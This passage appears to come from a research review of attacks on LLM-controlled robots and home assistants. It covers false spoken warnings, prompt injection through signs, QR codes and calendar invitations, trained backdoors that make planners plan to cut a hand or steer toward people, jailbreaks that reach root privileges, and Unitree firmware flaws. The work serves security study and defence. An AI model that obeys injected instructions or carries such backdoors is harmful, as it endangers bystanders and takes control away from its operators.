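But the attempts were not independent, because success depended almost entirely on the wording. One wording succeeded all 30 times and another 28 times out of 30, while the other 17 never succeeded. An attacker who picked one of the 19 wordings at random and repeated it ten times would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. Trying ten different wordings would raise the chance to about 77%, and an attacker who already knew which wording worked would need only one attempt. The 10.2% figure mainly reflects how many ineffective wordings Dorzhiev included, so it would change with a different list.

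The false-alarm result is also less certain than it looks. If the filter wrongly blocks a share q of harmless commands, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 20 is (1 − q)²⁰. The largest q that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the filter blocks no more than about 14% of harmless commands. At that rate, a robot that receives 50 harmless commands a day would wrongly block seven. To lower that limit to 1%, Dorzhiev would have needed to test about 300 harmless commands with no false alarms.

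The calculation also assumes that the 20 commands resemble ordinary use, which they probably don't. Each one named only one zone, and one of the filter's rules blocks any message that names both zones. That rule stopped many of the disguised attacks, but as described, it would also block a legitimate order to carry something from one zone to the other.

### False warnings that make a robot stop

A robot should stop if a bystander shouts that somebody is in the way, so it can't listen only to its operator. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this by adding short false warnings to the transcript of what a simulated household robot heard. The attacker's aim was to stop the robot from working, and the model could comply without breaking any of its rules.

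Four models chose the robot's next action from an image, the conversation so far and the transcript. With no defence, they stopped in response to 10–40% of the 15 warnings, depending on the model. The five most effective warnings stopped them 68% of the time on average. Two different warnings usually worked better than one warning repeated. The researchers suggest that the models treated the different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, which would be reasonable if the warnings had come from separate sources.

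This tendency may not come from safety training. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its learned refusals removed, and it stopped about as often as the original, 14.5% of the time compared with 13.8%.

They then tried different system instructions, including the undefended version. The table shows how often the five most effective warnings stopped the robot.

| What the instructions told the model | Average of four models | Range |
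|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | 68% | 45–84% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 39–94% |
| Check warnings against the camera image | 31% | 10–71% |
| Continue cautiously and ask a person | 24% | 8–45% |
| Work through a list of checks first | 22% | 12–34% |
| Ignore everything in the audio transcript | 12% | 2–30% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings | 9% | 0–30% |

Telling the model to obey only registered voices helped least, because a transcript contains no voice to check. Telling it to ignore all audio reduced stops much more, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Every defence that cut false stops also made the robot less responsive to real danger.

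If a true warning and a false one produce the same transcript, and nothing else the model receives is different, the model is equally likely to stop the robot for either. No rewording of its instructions can make the robot stop for fewer false alarms without also making it stop for fewer real ones. To tell them apart, the robot needs more information, such as a camera view of the hazard, a motor temperature or confirmation of who spoke. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend verifying speakers before their words reach the model and adding safety mechanisms outside it.

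Counting only stops also misses some of the disruption, which makes the instruction to ignore audio look much more effective than it was. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in another 88% it spent its turn acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its work. It often did the same without an attack, but the researchers estimated that the attack itself still contributed about 32 percentage points.

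### How far the results apply outside the tests

Signs work much better at close range. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, measured this with six models and a camera-equipped ground vehicle. The success rate was 81–99% at 1 metre, depending on the model, but 5–36% at 5 metres. These rates are for the size of sign they used, and a robot may drive closer to a sign as it works. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, also found that distance mattered more than lighting, viewing angle or the sign's position.

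Viewing angle had a similar effect in the vehicle tests, where the success rate fell from 67–99% head-on to 3–31% at 60 degrees, although Ling and colleagues describe their attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint. Blur from driving over rough ground reduced the rate to 25–55%. Darkness made little difference, with rates of 55–97% at night. All these figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer, even if the model mentioned it while refusing to follow the sign.

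There is less evidence on weather and noise. Burbano and colleagues added artificial rain to their images, which reduced GPT-4o's rate in the car search from 91% to 80% and barely changed the landing result. They have not yet reported tests in real rain. In the sound experiments, *RIPA* used clear synthetic speech and transcribed each recording only once, while Steinberg and Gal inserted their warnings as text. Neither experiment shows how often a microphone in a busy warehouse would pick up the attacker's words.

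Most of the tests also let the model make the final decision. In the *CHAI* experiment, the commands to the small robot car depended on a camera image. A robot that also has a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive bumper that can halt the motors directly might stop before a collision, whatever its model decides. These sensors would not prevent attacks that involve no collision, such as one that makes an arm put fruit in the wrong basket.

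The driving results apply to only some kinds of vehicle. Burbano and colleagues explain that their attack needs a model that understands written language and would not work on simpler systems that only detect objects. Ling and colleagues note that models that understand language are still too slow for most safety-critical driving decisions, so developers mainly use them in supporting roles, such as describing a scene. The attack's 82% success rate in driving comes from a research system running on GPT-4o, so it is not an estimate for self-driving cars already on the road.

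## Experiments with models that carry hidden behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a robot's model during training. The robot then works normally until the trigger appears, so its owner has little reason to look for a problem. This attack starts much earlier than one that uses a hidden instruction on a sign, which works only if the robot reads the instruction and the model follows it.

### One planner, two kinds of plan

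In the notation used earlier, where a planner G turns the order u and the observations o into a plan, a planner with a backdoor, G′, behaves like this:

- without the trigger, G′(u, o) ≈ G(u, o)
- with the trigger, G′(u, o) = p*, the attacker's plan

The trigger may be a word in the order, an object in view or something about the robot itself.

A buyer normally tests a robot by counting how many of a sample of ordinary jobs it completes. If a share q of those jobs contains the trigger, the chance that n jobs expose the backdoor is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the attacker picks a trigger that never comes up in ordinary work, q is zero and no number of ordinary jobs will expose the backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written after a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which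 they call trojans. They also consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the data and models it takes from others.

A company that provides example plans or recorded demonstrations could plant a backdoor by altering some of them, and so could anyone with access to the service that tunes the model for a particular job. Someone could also publish a finished model that contains a backdoor. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker of this last kind, who tunes a general model for driving or housework before releasing it to the public.

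Users who compared the backdoored model with the original would have good reason to choose the backdoored one. In one of the driving tests, GPT-3.5 made the right decision 68.8% of the time before tuning, 100% after clean tuning and 99.2% after tuning with a backdoor.

An attack can work even if the planner has no hidden behaviour. Huang and colleagues describe TrojanRobot, an attack that inserts an extra VLM between the planning and perception software. When the trigger is in view, this VLM changes the instructions that pass between the two.

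### A backdoor in a small add-on

Many robots can share one LLM on a central server, each with a small add-on that adapts the LLM to its job. In one common design, the add-on is a set of learned numbers that is fed into the model before the order. It works a little like system instructions, except that people can't read it.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University showed in *MuTRAP* (2025) that altering this add-on is enough. The robotics conference IROS accepted the paper for 2026. The attacker in the study either supplies the examples used to tune the add-on or has access to the tuning itself, but cannot alter the central LLM or the robot's hardware. The add-on contains only a few hundred thousand numbers, whereas most of the models tested had 6–8 billion.

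The researchers tuned seven models to plan household tasks and gave each one two triggers. Either trigger was supposed to make the model plan to find a knife, pick it up and cut someone's hand. The table shows how often plans made without a trigger were free of the harmful step, and the attack success rate for each trigger.

| Model | No harmful step without a trigger | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
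| GPT2-Large | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

In a further test, the two triggers produced two different harmful plans, and each worked 99.1% of the time. An attacker could therefore prepare several kinds of harm in advance and choose between them later.

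The success rates include partial credit for incomplete plans. A plan that fetched the knife but never used it would still score two out of three. But an incomplete plan loses at least a third of its score, so even at the lowest rate, 97.3%, at most 3 × 2.7% = 8.1% of plans were incomplete.

The first column of figures shows only that the planner did not propose cutting anyone, not that it did the job properly. Al Nahian and colleagues tested task performance separately by running six ordinary tasks in a simulated home with five of the models. The clean planners completed 37.4–68.8% of the tasks on average, depending on the model, and the backdoored ones completed 44.5–70.7%. Every model did slightly better on average with the backdoor than without it.

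Success rates on individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. For example, GPT2-Large's success rate at petting a cat fell from 76.9% to 49.2%, while Llama-2's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Such changes probably come from ordinary differences between tuning runs, and a buyer would struggle to spot signs of sabotage among them.

### Words that set it off by accident

A backdoor is easier to find if the wrong words also activate it. Al Nahian and colleagues measured how often this happens in GPT2-Large by adding words that were not triggers. When they chose the real triggers as earlier studies had, other words set off the harmful plan 71.6% of the time in a planner with ten triggers and 40.3% in one with twenty. With their own method of choosing triggers, the rates were 2.5% and 1.6%. They think the earlier method produced higher rates because the planner could not distinguish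 its triggers from other stray words, so it reacted to almost any of them.

This matters because a tester who can set off the backdoor with a wrong guess does not need to know the trigger. At 71.6%, two stray words would have a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor. At 2.5%, the tester would need about 119 words for a 95% chance:

1 − (1 − 0.025)¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.95

That is still a small number of tests for software, so a 2.5% rate does not make a backdoor undetectable. But the tester has to think of adding stray words to the orders, which nobody testing ordinary jobs would do. The calculation also treats each word as an independent try, and the 2.5% comes from one old model that is much smaller than the other six.

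Testing with ordinary orders might also have exposed some of the backdoored planners. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B scored 99.4%, which means that roughly six in every thousand of its plans contained a harmful step without any trigger. A buyer who ran 300 ordinary orders and read every plan would have had about an 84% chance of seeing at least one harmful step. The same test would probably have found nothing wrong with GPT-J-6B or Llama-2-7B, which scored 100%.

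Sampling a model's random outputs is a less promising way to find its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers generated 512 random outputs from a language model with a known backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The model did not control a robot, but this method would presumably work no better on a robot's planner.

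### The toy knife and the toy hand

The Binghamton team also put a backdoored planner on a physical robot, an arm with a gripper on a wheeled base. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. The researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and included a trigger in the request. The robot started plausibly by putting the apple on the cutting board, but then took the knife and used it on the toy hand.

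The researchers give no success rate for this demonstration, but it shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, which the simulated results could not show. Its success also depended on the rest of the software, which let the robot's cutting action accept a hand as the thing to cut. A conventional check that allowed only food would have rejected the last step, whatever the planner had learned.

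Al Nahian and colleagues did not test any defence in this work, although the same group has also built one, called PROTEA.

### Backdoors in the commands themselves

In some robots, the LLM turns an order directly into a command in a fixed format, without writing a plan first, and other software passes the command to the wheels. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) put backdoors into add-ons for four models with 7–9 billion parameters and used them to drive a small robot car. When an order contained the trigger phrase, the car was supposed to turn left, whatever the operator had asked for.

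The first version of the backdoor failed because it changed the instruction that the model wrote in words, but the model produced the command in a separate step, where it usually went back to the operator's order. A second version hid the backdoor in the commands themselves and succeeded about 83% of the time on average. The BadRobot experiments showed that a model can refuse in words and still act. When the first version of the backdoor failed, by contrast, the words were hostile and the action was harmless, so a monitor that read only the words would have raised a false alarm.

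The backdoored models carried out more than 93% of ordinary commands correctly, compared with nearly 100% before the attack. A buyer who noticed the drop would be more likely to blame poor tuning than sabotage. The researchers also tried a second LLM that compared each command with the operator's order. This cut the attack success rate to about 20%, but increased the car's response time from less than one second to 8–9 seconds.

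### Triggers that come from the robot's own movements

Someone has to get a trigger word into the robot's order. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, Michigan Technological University, 2026) describes a trigger that nobody has to say or show. It is a particular series of the robot's own past movements, which the robot keeps in memory so that it does not go round in circles.

The attacker in this scenario sells a ready-made robot controller as an online service and hides the rule in the system instructions, which the customer cannot see. The model is unaltered and only follows its instructions, so strictly speaking this was not a trained backdoor. The researchers tested three models with 27–72 billion parameters on simulated robot dogs that had to find their way out of a room. The hidden rule made the robot stop, and the attack counted as successful if the robot was still in the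 room after four minutes.

The attack succeeded in 269 of 270 trials, and in the other the robot had left the room before the attack began. This result is less surprising than it sounds, because these models are good at following written rules. The researchers also inserted the series of movements into the robot's memory, so the trials do not show how often a robot would make those movements on its own. That frequency matters because the attacker could wait months for the sabotage if the movements were rare, and the customer would soon notice it if they were common.

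Without the trigger, the robots escaped in 240 of the 270 trials. The researchers take this as evidence that the hidden rule did not affect normal work, but they did not run the same controller without the rule for comparison.

*StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026), a later study from the same university, did train the behaviour into the model. The trigger was a pattern of forces on a robot dog's feet. When it appeared, the planner was supposed to send the robot towards an object that stood in for a person. On samples of simulated data, the planner chose the attacker's target in 61 of 80 cases with the trigger (76%), 6 of 80 cases where something else, such as a bump against a wall, had disturbed the readings, and 1 of 80 ordinary cases.

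The researchers suggest that 76% is a low estimate, because a robot crossing the ground in question would take several readings and have several chances to react. More readings would also mean more false alarms. If five readings were independent, the chance of at least one reaction would rise from 76% to 99.9% with the trigger, and from 7.5% to 32% during ordinary bumps. A robot that headed for people that often would soon raise suspicion.

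The 76% is also in some doubt. All 124 genuine triggers in the team's labelled data went into the training set. The researchers describe the 80 triggers in the test as held out but do not explain where they came from, so the planner may already have been trained on some of them.

### Objects that make an industrial arm fail

The best physical evidence comes from models that turn camera images directly into movements. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered a few of the recorded demonstrations used to train two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to sort screws or pack parts. The trigger was an everyday workshop object. When it was in view, the arms failed as the researchers intended, for example by dropping a part, in 36 of 40 runs. Without it, they worked correctly in 37 of 40.

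The researchers kept the sabotaged movements within the arms' normal limits on speed and force, so a protective stop that detects violent or impossible movements would not trigger when an arm dropped a screw. Staying within those limits reduces the physical danger, but a factory could produce faulty goods for some time before anyone suspected the robot.

### What the attacker would still need

MuTRAP's models were small and open, and Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test proprietary ones. Jiao and colleagues had partly filled this gap in 2024 by using the makers' own tuning services to put backdoors into GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2. In their driving tests, a trigger word activated the backdoor every time in both models. Those models are now old, and the tuning services may check customers' data more carefully than they did then.

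Size alone does not seem to protect a model from poisoned training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 altered documents were enough to compromise language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. None of those models controlled a robot, and today's leading models are much larger.

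The need for a place in the supply chain is a more serious obstacle. The Binghamton team's reply, which Van Wonderen quoted, is that many robotics companies do not train their own LLMs. That is a fair point about their dependence on others, but it does not quite fit MuTRAP, which leaves the central LLM clean. That attack depends on who tunes the add-on and who supplies the examples. A company that tuned the add-on itself, using its own data, would be protected from this attack, though not from a backdoor already in the model it had bought.

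Fine-tuning a bought model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Inject Once Survive Later* that a backdoor in a shared VLA survived the user's own fine-tuning on clean data, with an attack success rate of 79.8% on a physical arm. In the experiment with the FANUC and xArm, the attack still worked in three or four out of five runs after further training on clean examples. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

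Someone or something must also supply the trigger. In MuTRAP, the trigger has to be in the order. An attacker who can change the order could often just ask for something harmful, but the backdoor gets round any refusal and the rest of the order can look innocent. Jiao and colleagues also tried using particular road scenes as triggers, which an attacker could arrange without access to the car. These worked 36–100% of the time, depending on the model and the test, but similar harmless scenes also set off the backdoor in 2–42% of cases.

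## Public demonstrations on commercial robots and home devices

Security researchers have also attacked robots and home devices in front of audiences, mostly at hacking contests and conferences. Unlike many of the laboratory experiments, these demonstrations usually involve products people can buy. But the presenters choose the robot, place and time, and they rarely report how often the attack fails.

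### Two humanoids on a stage in Shanghai

In autumn 2025, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu of the security research firm DARKNAVY took control of a Unitree humanoid robot at GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai. The most detailed account is a blog post, Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), which cites no source. According to the post, the robot cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and was connected to the internet. The researchers spoke to its built-in AI assistant and exploited a flaw in it to gain full control of the robot. They then used this robot to take control of a second one, which was offline, in less than three minutes. A hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

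The post opens with a warning that one whispered word could be enough to control an army of robots. However, GEEKCON's *Honor Roll* (2025) describes Qu and Xu's entry as a remote hijack that used several previously unknown flaws, so the spoken command probably only gave them initial access. The same page shows that DARKNAVY founded and organises GEEKCON, so its researchers won a special award at their own firm's event. The contest was therefore not an independent test, though this is no reason to think they faked the result. The contest's rules also warn against judging a product's security on a single measure.

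One success rules out only success rates below 5%, by the calculation applied earlier to RoboPAIR's 35 successes. The real rate on that stage was probably much higher, since few teams would risk a public attack that usually failed. But teams learn from rehearsal only how well the attack works on their own robots in their own set-up. In a hotel lobby, the attack could work only if the assistant were switched on, online and able to hear the attacker, and the robot were running software with the same flaws.

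Qu later gave a separate demonstration to a reporter from the Chinese business news service Yicai. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a Unitree humanoid that stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist, under Qu's command. Qu's colleague Xuangan Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. A model that was better at refusing would not have prevented an attack of this kind, because the attacker's commands do not go through the model.

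### Which radio link reached the second robot

Fanatical Futurist's post says the two robots in Shanghai were linked by NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which works over a few centimetres. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions only short-range wireless signals.

The researchers' own account makes near-field communication (NFC) unlikely. Qu, Xu and Xiao presented their wider study of Unitree's robots in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025. Their summary refers to "near-field radios", but the short-range radios it names are Bluetooth and LoRa, a low-power radio system that the robot's handheld remote control uses. A reader could easily mistake "near-field radios" for NFC.

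The summary does not describe the Shanghai demonstration, in which the researchers may have used either Bluetooth or LoRa. The team found that it could control other people's robots over LoRa. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that different researchers had found earlier. Disconnecting a robot from the internet would not protect it from either attack, because its radio would still accept signals from nearby.

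### From the assistant to the whole computer

According to *39C3*, a report on the Hamburg talk by the German technology site heise, Unitree's G1 humanoid uses OpenAI's ChatGPT model to turn voice commands into actions. The researchers worded their sentences so that the model went beyond the robot's usual movements and issued commands to its operating system. The robot ran these commands with root privileges, which allow an administrator to read or change anything on the computer.

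This was a jailbreak, since Qu and colleagues addressed the assistant directly, though they also call it a prompt injection. In the 2024 jailbreaks of the Go2, the attacker could only choose from functions that the robot dog's assistant already offered. The G1 jailbreak led to root privileges, which let the researchers watch through the camera, use the speaker and control the robot without further requests to the model.

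This was possible because a stranger's words could change what the model did, and because the robot's software gave the model's output far more power than a voice assistant needs. The National Cyber Security Centre suggested, in its comparison with SQL injection, that developers may never fully remove the first weakness. The second is an ordinary design fault. If Unitree ran the assistant under an account that could request only approved movements, a successful jailbreak could still make the robot wave or walk, but it should not give the attacker control of the whole computer.

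Because the attack also relied on excessive privileges, this single demonstration is better evidence about other G1s than it would be if the attack depended on the model alone. Those privileges are the same on every robot with the same software, while a sentence that works on a model once may fail the next time because the model's answers vary with the conversation and with each update.

The punches in Hamburg are weaker evidence of what a spoken sentence can do, because the researchers had modified the robot in advance. Unitree sells a cheaper G1, the Air, whose software blocks some complex movements. After two weeks of work on the code that protected these limits, the researchers altered the robot's built-in software, unlocked the blocked movements and added dangerous ones. heise reports that they then showed a robot hitting a test dummy on a codeword. An attacker who had taken over a robot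 might be able to install similar changes. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the robot in the Shanghai contest needed the same preparation.

### The cloud service and Unitree's response

An attacker who has to speak to a robot must normally be near it. Qu and colleagues also found a flaw in the cloud service that Unitree uses to manage its robots. By combining it with the flaw in the assistant, they could take full control of a robot over the internet. They describe the cloud flaw both as affecting any G1 that is online and as affecting any Unitree robot that is online. The narrower claim is safer, because their talk concentrated on Unitree's humanoids and the company's robot dogs may run different software.

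heise adds that the password for remote access was often easy to work out, and that an attacker could in theory coordinate thousands of hijacked robots. The researchers put G1 sales at more than 50,000, but this looks too high. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), and that made it the world's largest supplier. At that rate, 50,000 would take about nine years. A figure in the thousands is more plausible for the time of the talk, and only the robots that were online would have been within reach of the cloud flaw.

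The radio link to the handheld remote had no encryption and only weak checks on who was sending commands. In a recorded demonstration, the researchers controlled a G1 without having touched it or known its pairing password. Unitree replied that it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware, so existing robots will presumably remain vulnerable. heise does not report a response from the company on the assistant or the cloud service.

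Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, but Qiao found that two other Chinese manufacturers, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had not yet done so. Xiao told Qiao that his team had taken control of a Deep Robotics robot dog in only an hour. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, blamed the industry's stage of development. About 80% of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in the previous year. Manufacturers often left remote login and direct motor control switched on to help developers test and change the machines, whereas car makers usually switch such functions off before sale. A university laboratory may need these functions, but they become a risk when someone takes the same robot into a public place.

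### A robot dog that took orders from its surroundings

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated an attack on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the briefing, which BT6 called "Kinetic Prompt Injection". The team ran the dog with two versions of Google's planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. They attacked it only through its ordinary camera and microphone, without stealing a password, breaking into the controller or changing the dog's built-in software.

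In one test, people spoke near the dog. The model treated their words as part of its situation and could choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared what the dog did before, during and after the speech. The team also tried the attack through the camera, including with a QR code containing an instruction to run to a particular kind of person and jump. The headline of the Russian report claims that the dog attacked a person, but the text says only that its behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

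Like the *CHAI* signs, the code worked because the model treated something in view as an instruction. BT6's test adds a walking robot and newer models, one of which Google had announced only in July. But the Go2's assistant apparently ran on an OpenAI model in the 2024 experiments, so BT6 presumably connected the robot to Gemini itself. If so, the result depends partly on how BT6 did this, including any system instructions it gave the model about voices and signs. A company that connected the two more carefully might get a different result.

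BT6 divides the failures into three classes, which are easier to see with an example. Suppose a guard tells a robot dog to wait beside a door:

- **Movement against the task.** Something the dog sees or hears makes it leave the door and run at a visitor, contrary to its order or its safety rules.
- **Displacement of the operator.** The dog starts to treat the attacker's material as the source of its orders, so the guard is no longer the one in charge.
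- **Later orders ignored.** The guard calls the dog back, but because of what it took in earlier, it ignores the order, delays it or interprets it in its own way.

These classes overlap, since a robot dog that has accepted orders from a new source will probably also leave the door. The last class is the most worrying for people nearby. The attacker's words can still influence the planner after the speaker has left or the QR code is out of view. The guard's call to stop may fail when it is needed if it has to pass through the same model.

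Antipov gives no success rate or number of attempts for any of the three classes, and includes no response from Unitree or Google. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether BT6 showed a reliable attack or only the few successes among many attempts.

The team also examined the Go2's built-in software and reported a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and a skill whose name refers to attacking people, though the name alone does not show what the skill does. The obstacle command is more significant, because the Pennsylvania researchers got the Go2's assistant to call such a function in 2024.

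### A calendar invitation that operated a home

An attacker can cause movement in someone's home without a robot. At Black Hat a year earlier, Ben Nassi, Or Yair and Stav Cohen showed how a Google Calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate household devices. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), reports that they turned on a boiler, opened windows and switched on lights.

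The attacker altered only the title of a calendar invitation, hiding an instruction in it. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, the assistant read the title along with the real events. Google had restricted how one part of Gemini could trigger another, so that reading a calendar would not lead directly to operating a device. To get around this, the attacker wrote the instruction to take effect only after an ordinary reply from the user later in the conversation. Gemini then operated the device as if the user had asked for it.

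This was a prompt injection, like a hostile sign in front of a camera, but the attacker could be anywhere. Witts (2025), in *Google's Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*, reports that the attacker needed only the victim's email address and basic skills. The attack also required the victim to have suitable devices connected to Gemini, ask about the calendar and then reply in the expected way. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses a related attack that streamed video of the victim, notes that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the hidden instruction will take effect. But an invitation costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker could try many people.

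The home attack was one of 15 that the researchers demonstrated. Others included phishing, deleting appointments and locating the victim. The team rated such attacks "very likely" to be practical and classed 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical risks. These are judgements about danger, so the 73% is not an attack success rate. The paper rated the operational impact for household devices as minor because the user could easily reverse what Gemini had done. That is fair for a light, but an open window could matter more if the owner were away and a burglar had sent the invitation, which the researchers did not test.

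The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google paid them a reward. By the time they spoke in August, Google had introduced several layers of protection, which it described in a June blog post. TMCnet's *Hackers Exploit Google Gemini to Hijack Smart Home Devices* lists filtering, changes to the AI's safety measures and more requests for user confirmation. Google runs Gemini on its own servers, so it could change the service without customers having to buy new hardware, as G1 owners must do to remove the radio flaw.

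A filter may miss a hostile instruction if an attacker rewords it. A confirmation request can still work in that case, because it gives the user a chance to notice that they never asked for the window to open. It offers much less protection to someone who approves such requests out of habit. Witts does not report a repeat of the 15 attacks against the new protections, so it is unclear how well they work against this method.

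## Disclosed flaws that let outsiders take control of robots

Google's filters and confirmation requests help only if the attacker has to go through Gemini. An attacker who takes over a robot through an ordinary security flaw may not need to fool the AI. Someone who controls the robot's computer can rewrite the system instructions of the planner G, replace the policy Π with an altered one, or send motor commands c directly. The first two attacks would be harder to notice than the third, because the robot would still be taking its orders from an AI model.

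*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes security researcher Olivier Laflamme's list of what an attacker could do after taking over a Unitree G1 humanoid. The list includes spying through the camera and microphone, altering the AI models stored on the robot, and switching off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). Laflamme presents these as possibilities. Researchers who disclose such flaws usually stop once they have shown they can take control.

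### One set of keys for every robot

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth function that connects a new Unitree robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted the set-up messages sent over Bluetooth, but they all used the same keys, which Makris had already made public in July. The check on the sender was also trivial to pass, and the software used the network details with root privileges without checking them first. Anyone within Bluetooth range could therefore take full control of the robot's computer.

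The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share the same firmware (built-in software), according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an official US record. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris told *IEEE Spectrum* that an attacker could install hidden software that stole data and blocked later updates. Blocking updates could keep the owner from ever receiving the fix.

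The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future", without giving a date. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but said that securing one properly meant hacking it first, which few owners could do. Makris was also worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who had begun testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored his attempts to warn them. He did not report any attack on the police robot.

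Makris had previously found a remote-access service, catalogued as CVE-2025-2894, on Unitree's older Go1 robot dog. Unitree had not documented the service, which let the company, or anyone else with the right key, control the robot over the internet. *IEEE Spectrum* calls this a backdoor, in the older sense of a concealed way into a computer, not behaviour trained into a model. Makris asked whether Unitree was adding such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and considered both equally bad. The flaw alone does not establish which, since manufacturers also use remote access for customer support. Either way, owners cannot decide to switch off a service they do not know about. Because this one depended on an online connection, shutting it down centrally would protect every Go1 without updating the robots.

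### The G1 flaws of August 2026

Laflamme published two more flaws on 27 August 2026, both in the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the ordinary G1. Each gave an attacker root privileges on the computer that controls the robot's movement.

Exploiting the first flaw, CVE-2026-76639, required access to the robot's network but no login. Part of the problem was that the software around the robot's AI chatbot accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it was saving them. The attacker did not have to manipulate the chatbot through prompts. A manufacturer that adds an AI assistant to a robot also adds conventional software, which can have conventional security flaws.

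The second, CVE-2026-76640, worked from Bluetooth range. Unitree's protection was better here than in UniPwn, because each robot had its own key, which only the company's cloud service could unlock. However, the service unlocked the key for any Unitree account without checking that the account holder owned the robot. Laflamme then used further errors in the robot's Wi-Fi set-up software to take control. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes the attack as needing no credentials, but Laflamme's version needed a Unitree account, which anyone could get for free.

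Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before Laflamme published, and he confirmed that it stopped the exact attack he had demonstrated. The check did not correct the errors in the robot itself, so someone who already had the key, or whose account was linked to that robot, could still have got in. No firmware version had a confirmed fix for either flaw when The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) appeared on 28 August. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it himself.

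Laflamme described his dealings with Unitree as close to ideal, and the company paid him a reward of several thousand dollars. This was a large change from Makris's experience a year earlier, perhaps partly because of Unitree's new security department. But new flaws have continued to appear. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness that could let an outsider alter a firmware update and have the robot still accept it. The weakness appeared to affect everything Unitree was selling in February 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another Go2 flaw, published on 24 October, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and no known use by attackers.

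### Whether one hacked robot could infect the next

A robot with Bluetooth can send messages as well as receive them, so a hacked robot could attack others nearby. Makris and Finisterre warned that UniPwn could spread this way and create a botnet, a group of hacked machines under one attacker's control. Laflamme tested this with his own method on two G1 robots in one room. The closest public evidence before his test was the Shanghai demonstration, which also involved two robots.

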